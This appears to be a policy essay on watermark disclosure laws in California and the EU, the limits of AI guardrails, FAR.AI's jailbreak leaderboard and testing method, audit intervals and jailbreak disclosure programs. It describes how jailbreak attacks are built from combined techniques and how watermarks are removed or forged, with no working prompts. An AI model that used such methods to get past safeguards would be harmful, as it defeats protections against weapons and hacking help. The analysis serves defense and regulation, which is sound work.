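The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. An amendment moved its operative date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The pictures, video and audio these systems generate, but not the text, must carry a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible."

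This sounds stricter than the EU's rule, and it may be in one respect, because the clause on removal mentions neither cost nor the generally acknowledged state of the art. A court could therefore expect a company to use an effective but expensive watermark that few others have adopted. The EU's wording would give the company more room to wait.

But the feasibility condition can also make the clause much weaker. *Watermarks in the Sand* proved that, under two assumptions, a patient attacker can remove any watermark, so a "permanent" mark is probably not feasible. If public tools can remove every available mark in minutes, a company can argue that a mark that is "extraordinarily difficult" to remove is not feasible either, and that it need only use the best of several weak marks.

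The disclosure must also follow widely accepted industry standards. TechInformed notes that California's law doesn't name C2PA's standard, and the EU Code's drafters say watermarks still lack common standards. A company that wants its disclosure to be both standardized and hard to remove will probably combine signed metadata with a watermark, as in Europe. The chairs of the group that wrote the EU Code's marking rules have called the EU and Californian rules aligned, which is true of the marks embedded in pictures but not of text.

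Senator Becker, who wrote the law, concedes that some marking methods can't yet withstand attacks or even changes such as file compression, according to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of his bill to revise the law. The bill would drop the million-user threshold and let companies rely on compatible detectors made by others. It was still waiting for an Assembly vote on August 10.

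Under the Californian law, a violation costs $5,000, and each day counts separately. If a weak watermark counts as one violation per day, a year would cost about $1.8 million, far less than the EU's maximum fine. A company that learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure must revoke the license within 96 hours, but the Californian law sets no deadline for when outsiders learn to remove the mark.

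From 2028, makers of new cameras will have to embed hidden disclosures by default, as far as technically feasible. Nikon first responded to its signing flaw by suspending the feature. A manufacturer that did the same once the rule applied would have to argue that embedding a disclosure it could no longer trust wasn't technically feasible.

### High-risk systems and powerful models

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout each system's life. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products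 such as medical devices.

A provider needs to respond to an attack and resolve it only if prevention has failed, so the drafters evidently expected some attacks to succeed. If a provider has reason to think that its system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The marking Code contains no requirement as strict.

Harmonized standards will largely determine what counts as appropriate. Once the EU has listed such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it complies with the requirements the standard covers. But the first one published, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning a company's internal procedures, and sets no level of resistance to attack. The European standards bodies assigned robustness and cybersecurity to separate standards. The European Commission took its definition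 of "state of the art" for watermarks from its 2025 request for the high-risk standards, so disputes about when a new attack counts are likely to arise over those standards too.

The safety chapter of a different voluntary code, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), covers safeguards against misuse of the most powerful models. Signatories promise safety measures that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. The requirement to consider release matters most for open-weight models. Signatories must also consider how likely a measure is to become less effective.

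The word "sufficiently" matters because if one universal jailbreak were enough to fail the test, every system UK AISI had examined by December 2025 would have failed. Instead, the developer has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it must update its report to the EU's AI Office if new evidence seriously undermines that judgment. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must add protections or restrict or withdraw the model. This is more sensible than requiring an unbreakable filter, but it lets the developer make the first judgment about its own product.

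### A named technique or a flexible duty

A law that named a technique would be easier to follow and enforce. If the EU required SynthID watermarks, a company would know how to comply, and an inspector could check by running a few pictures through the detector. But if someone published a way to defeat the watermark, the company could not lawfully replace it with a better one until lawmakers changed the law.

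California's experience suggests that lawmakers would struggle to keep up with the technology. The state passed its disclosure law in 2024 and amended it in 2025, before it took effect. By June 2026, Becker was saying that the law did not accurately describe the leading technologies, even though it had never named a specific technology.

A required technique would also give attackers a single target. This is already happening to some extent, since OpenAI and Nvidia have adopted SynthID. The EU Code may encourage more sharing, because it requires signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027. A shared watermark is more convenient for fact-checkers, but one tool could then remove the marks of several companies.

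Flexible wording avoids these problems, but companies and regulators then have to argue about what good practice was on a given date. Suppose a regulator fines a company for keeping a broken watermark for six months. The company could reply that experts had not yet accepted the attack, that the alternative was unproven, or that six months was timely. It could make each argument in good faith, but it could not have reliably predicted whether it would win. This is especially hard for small firms, because few can afford to pay someone to follow research on attacks.

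The EU Code is a reasonable compromise. It names two kinds of technique but no product, and it keeps the two-layer rule only "so long as" no single technique is good enough. Its main weakness is that it never states how much resistance to attack is enough, which leaves the hardest question to each company and, later, to a regulator.

### The day after a public break

Suppose a provider has signed the Code, and a researcher releases a tool that removes the watermark from its image generator's pictures in seconds without visible damage. The provider must keep marking its pictures as before. The watermark may still expose careless users.

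The provider also has to find out whether the tool works and whether a better watermark is available. If one is, the provider must adopt it in a timely way. That might take weeks for a mark added to finished pictures and longer for one built into the model's weights. If the tool also defeats every competing mark, the provider may have no legal shortcoming to correct, but it should document the comparison in case a regulator asks.

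Google may already be close to that position, since Cao and colleagues' attack also seriously damaged, on average, the other watermarks they tested. OpenAI's position would be more awkward, because it uses SynthID but depends on Google to repair it. Under the Code, a company that relies on someone else's watermark remains responsible for its own compliance.

Bontcheva and colleagues allow a company to retire a detector only if the replacement is at least as good and still recognizes the old marks on pictures already in circulation. This rule is right when people have learned to remove a mark, because the old pictures that still carry it remain correctly identified. It works badly when people have learned to forge a mark, because the new detector would have to keep recognizing one that anyone could plant on a real photograph.

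The company could reduce the harm by having the detector attach a warning whenever it finds the old mark. The Code also requires the company to offer users a signed, time-stamped copy of each result. A newspaper that kept these copies could identify the pictures it checked after the forgery tool appeared and examine them again.

Neither the Code nor California's law explicitly requires the company to announce that its watermark has been broken. Someone who checks a picture after that and finds no watermark may not know that the result is now much less informative.

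## Standards and audits that expect a defense to fail

If NIST's Apostol Vassilev is right that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, no company can meet a standard that requires an unbreakable defense. A standard could still require companies to make attacks difficult and to fix broken defenses quickly.

### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It was published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026. In the paper, a policy defines which prompts an AI system should block, and a checker is any program that can verify proofs of statements about those prompts.

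For any large number n, only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. But infinitely many prompts violate the policy, because anyone can lengthen a hostile prompt by adding harmless words. So the statement "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program consists of fixed instructions plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction,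 so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

This version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of prompts. Vassilev assumes here that the system has far fewer rules than there are possible hostile prompts, since otherwise a developer could in principle list every hostile prompt.

Applying these theorems to jailbreaks is less certain. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. A filter that refused everything would also stop every hostile prompt, so the conclusion needs the further premise that the system must keep answering ordinary requests in ambiguous human language. Vassilev supports this premise with examples, such as a question about how people break banks'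 encryption, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the wording may not show which. UK AISI's tests already supported the practical conclusion without the proof.

Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding a hostile prompt. It also doesn't establish how much effort a search would take or how often one would succeed. The theorem applies equally to filters that an amateur can break in ten minutes and filters that hold up against a government for ten years.

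NIST concludes that developers should abandon the "one and done" model of security. It recommends that testers constantly look for new hostile prompts, that developers update the guardrails against each one, and that organizations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so the theorem applies to it too, but the attacker may have to start searching again. Vassilev's goal is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have.

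### A minimum standard with a price

A standard can use that goal only if someone measures what it takes to break a defense. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, tried to do this in July 2026 with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no attack from a defined family should reliably get a model to give usable help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

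According to the *AI Security Leaderboard*, the family consists of combinations of 67 known techniques. Of these, 23 are ways of framing a request, 21 add something meant to make the model more compliant, 17 disguise the text or convert it to another medium, and six are follow-up messages. FAR.AI took most of the ideas from research papers, public code and online forums. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks, so the testers drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced colleague put together 500 more.

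Each attack first had to work on at least four of eight harmful requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. The testers ran the attacks that passed both rounds on the domain's full set of 72 requests. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 (75%). An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found it compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed.

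| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For the first two models, the cost is what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts this cost at $24 for Grok 4.5 in the hacking domain alone. FAR.AI also estimated the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, tries each candidate on a few requests, and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. In the same domain, that cost for Grok 4.5 is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the first test. The ranking of the models doesn't change, but a standard that set a minimum cost per jailbreak would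 also have to specify how to calculate it.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate is very probably below three in 1,000, so an attacker would need more than 330 tries on average. If FAR.AI had tested 2,000 attacks without success, the limit would have roughly doubled, even though the models were no stronger. The figure applies only to attackers who use FAR.AI's toolkit and search at random.

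### Why passing is not a certificate of security

A model that fails the standard can't withstand attacks that competitors' models already resist, which is good evidence that its safeguards are poor. Passing is much weaker evidence that safeguards are good, and FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health." FAR.AI used only static attacks, leaving out methods that adjust to the model's replies, including UK AISI's automated attack of February 2026. It also tested the models only in chat, not as agents, and didn't check whether their answers were accurate. None of the attacks broke GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in its own tests.

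Errors by the automated graders weaken the biology results especially. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but FAR.AI compared the graders with human judges and found that the graders had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If they miss a third of successes at random, an attack that works on all 72 requests will score only about 48, below the 54 needed to count as universal. These errors cast doubt on the result but don't disprove it, because the comparison included only 60 biology successes and the misses may be concentrated among borderline answers. There is less doubt for the Claude and GPT models, because human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 responses from earlier versions.

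A published standard also gives companies a reason to train against its list of attacks. FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted report before publication, and they could use it to block the particular combinations of attacks it describes without getting better at resisting others. FAR.AI plans to update the standard as attacks change, so a government that writes version 1.0 into a purchasing contract should decide in advance what happens when version 2.0 appears.

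Each new model also needs its own test. Experts built ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they built about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

### How cryptography plans for failure

Cryptographers have long expected some of their methods to fail. NIST chooses new methods through public contests, in which outsiders try to break each candidate before anyone has to rely on it. Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU* recounts how a candidate called SIKE advanced in July 2022 to the fourth round of a contest for encryption that quantum computers can't break. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack on SIKE that needed only an ordinary computer.

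The attack broke one version of SIKE in about 62 minutes on a single processor core, according to Communications of the ACM's *NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidate Cracked*. Castryck and Decru's abstract for *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* gives a time of about ten minutes. Larger keys did not make SIKE secure. Sutherland's *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022) reports that the version meant to be strongest lasted about 20 hours. But NIST had not adopted SIKE, so the contest had worked as intended.

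AI can now do some of this testing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

Methods that pass such a contest can still expire. US government agencies generally have to use encryption products validated under a standard called FIPS 140. A validation normally lasts five years, after which agencies should not buy the product for new systems unless its maker has renewed the validation. NIST also retires whole methods. Researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a method of computing hashes, in 2005 and a practical one in 2017. In December 2022, NIST set a deadline of the end of 2030 for phasing it out. This gives organizations time to find and replace every copy,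 but it also allows SHA-1 to stay in use for 13 years after the practical attack.

A planned schedule for moving to newer standards can prove too slow. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, and they are withholding their methods. Both companies now aim to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now as they had planned.

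### Where the comparison with cryptography fails

The companies can move to standards based on different mathematics. But the developer of a jailbreak filter can usually switch only to a similar filter, which may share the old one's weaknesses.

Cryptographers can also restore a safety margin more easily than developers of AI defenses can. The attack on HAWK cut the estimated work of breaking its smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Doubling the key size would restore the intended strength, though Anthropic notes that this would remove much of HAWK's appeal. A jailbreak filter has no equivalent setting, because lowering the score at which it blocks requests also makes it refuse more harmless ones.

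It is easier to agree that someone has broken a cipher than that someone has jailbroken a model. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that with a full attack like the one on HAWK, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. People who check a jailbreak have to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and may be unable to publish the answer for others to judge. Some attacks in cryptography are also hard to check. Claude took a week to find an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed almost a month to convince themselves it was correct.

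The greatest difference between ciphers and AI defenses is probably how long a design stays the same. A cipher can go through years of public review because its design doesn't change during that time. Anthropic described at least six versions of Constitutional Classifiers in about two years, so a review that took years would assess a version no longer in use. Expiry dates carry over to AI better than long contests do, but they have to be much closer together.

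### How often to audit

The EU's marking code doesn't set the interval between tests, but a simple model shows how much that interval matters. Suppose a defense has a half-life of h months, and an auditor tests it every L months. If the auditor finds it broken, the company immediately replaces it with another that has the same half-life.

The chance that the defense is still sound t months after an audit is 2^(−t/h). Averaging this from t = 0 to t = L gives the share of the time for which the defense is sound:

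(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ 2^(−t/h) dt = (h / (L ln 2)) · (1 − 2^(−L/h))

With a half-life of six months and yearly audits, the first factor is 6 / (12 × 0.693), or 0.72, and the second is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Their product is 54%.

| Half-life | Yearly audits | Quarterly audits | Monthly audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12% | 42% | 72% |
| 6 months | 54% | 85% | 94% |
| 2 years | 85% | 96% | 99% |

If a defense has a half-life of six months, moving from yearly to quarterly audits adds 31 percentage points to the share of time it is sound. Moving from quarterly to monthly adds only nine and triples the number of audits. Quarterly audits therefore look reasonable for such a defense, but they would be far too rare for one that lasts a month. If nobody re-tested the six-month defense during a four-year EU certificate, it would be sound for about 18% of that time.

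The risk of a break is constant in the model, so a defense that has survived a year is as likely to fail tomorrow as a new one. The real risk probably jumps when a stronger attack tool or a more valuable AI model comes out. A defense counts as broken once somebody has a working attack, even though the weakness may have been there from the start. Every break also counts as total, but a narrow bypass may leave most of the protection in place.

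The figures are also too favorable because they assume that audits catch every broken defense and that repairs are instant. If each audit misses half of the broken defenses, the 54% for yearly audits falls to 31%. If each repair takes a month, and the next audit comes a month after the repair, monthly audits keep the defense sound 85% of the time instead of 94%.

Nobody knows h well, and the earlier estimate of ten months is rough. A company could instead promise that its defense will be sound for at least a set share of the time, and let the auditor check. Anthropic's 2025 target of no more than one bad day in every five to ten is equivalent to a minimum of 80% to 90%. The target doesn't count jailbreaks that attackers keep secret.

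### Certifying the process or the result

An auditor can certify either that a defense withstood certain attacks or that the company has a working process for finding and fixing breaks. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, combines the two in its draft jailbreak benchmark. The benchmark measures how far a system's safety grade falls under widely known attacks, and it comes with a management system that makes such tests part of routine operations.

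A certificate for a company's process remains meaningful after its filter changes. Process auditors are also more likely to notice failures outside the filter, such as the contractors' chats that Anthropic left without bioweapon classifiers. But a company can hold every required meeting and file every report while its filter stops almost nothing. To guard against this, auditors could demand recent test results. They could also pick some past breaks at random and check when the company learned of each one and when the repair reached users.

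Any certificate for a test result should be dated and expire early. It should list the exact version tested and how much access, time and money the attackers had. A buyer could then see that "no universal jailbreak found" came after 1,500 static attacks in one case and months of expert work in another.

Frequent tests favor large companies, which can spread the cost over many customers. But a basic test need not be expensive. FAR.AI's averages imply that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting staff or the work of building the test. Adaptive attacks by experts cost much more. A small firm that builds on another company's model could rely on the developer's date-stamped results and pay only for tests of what it has added, but only if it hasn't fine-tuned the model.

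### Re-tests and repair deadlines

Audits on fixed dates can leave a known break unexamined for months, so a standard could also require a re-test whenever someone publishes a break. With a half-life of six months, a defense lasts 8.7 months on average. If the company learned of every break at once and repaired it within two weeks, the defense would be sound about 95% of the time, slightly more than with monthly audits. But a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret wouldn't trigger a re-test, so scheduled audits would still be necessary.

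If any screenshot could force a re-test, rivals and pranksters could keep a company permanently under audit. Even honest reports can overwhelm the people who check them. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which catalogs software flaws, said AI-assisted discovery was adding work at every stage from checking reports to repairing flaws. A standard could require a re-test only after an independent tester has reproduced the break and found it serious enough to justify one. For hacking, a finished version of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic drafted with its partners could help set the threshold.

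A maximum repair time would limit how long users depend on a defense the company knows is broken. It could also lead to hasty repairs that block more harmless requests, as happened in Anthropic's retraining experiment. Some flaws also need a new design. Google has argued against disclosure programs for jailbreaks partly because repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) disagrees, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

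Both could be right about different flaws, so two deadlines seem better than one. The company could have a few days to contain the problem, for instance by restricting the affected feature, and longer to repair it. C2PA's system for signed photographs already allows something similar, since an authority can revoke a certificate before the camera maker repairs the flaw. Neither deadline would help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

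### Who should receive reports

A deadline also gives companies a reason not to acknowledge a report, because the deadline runs from the acknowledgment. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, emailed Elon Musk's company xAI with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, in which a written record of a flaw might help prove negligence.

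Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a specific way to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic's own rules vary by program. Its program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but requires no nondisclosure agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company. Its bounty program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids researchers to disclose even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent.

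They propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year and grade them on a common scale. It would alert every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and keep the details secret for a limited time while the companies made repairs. Researchers could then publish their work and collect a reward. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long repairs took. Regulators could use these measurements in place of guesses about half-lives. Gleave's organization tests models for many developers and might gain work from such a system, but the approach is well established. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled ordinary software flaws in much this way since 1988.

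Part of the necessary software already exists. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. After consulting 49 experts, the researchers built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that requires only six fields and turns one set of answers into a report for many recipients. CERT staff can review these reports, give a flaw an official identification number and warn the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, write that FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it came out in July and delivered reports to only a few organizations.

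Companies can reasonably object that a clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. Sending each report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. But NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system usually soon exploit it in other systems that share it. Keeping a report within one company leaves the others exposed. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk of a leak by first sending only a description and a severity grade, then releasing the full prompt only to teams that need it to fix the weakness.

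Publishing the details after a fix is riskier for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because a technique that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model or on a later one, as some older jailbreaks did on Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential and let researchers describe their methods only in general terms. Outsiders would then find it harder to confirm a break and would have to trust the clearinghouse's graders, which is still better than trusting the company whose product failed.
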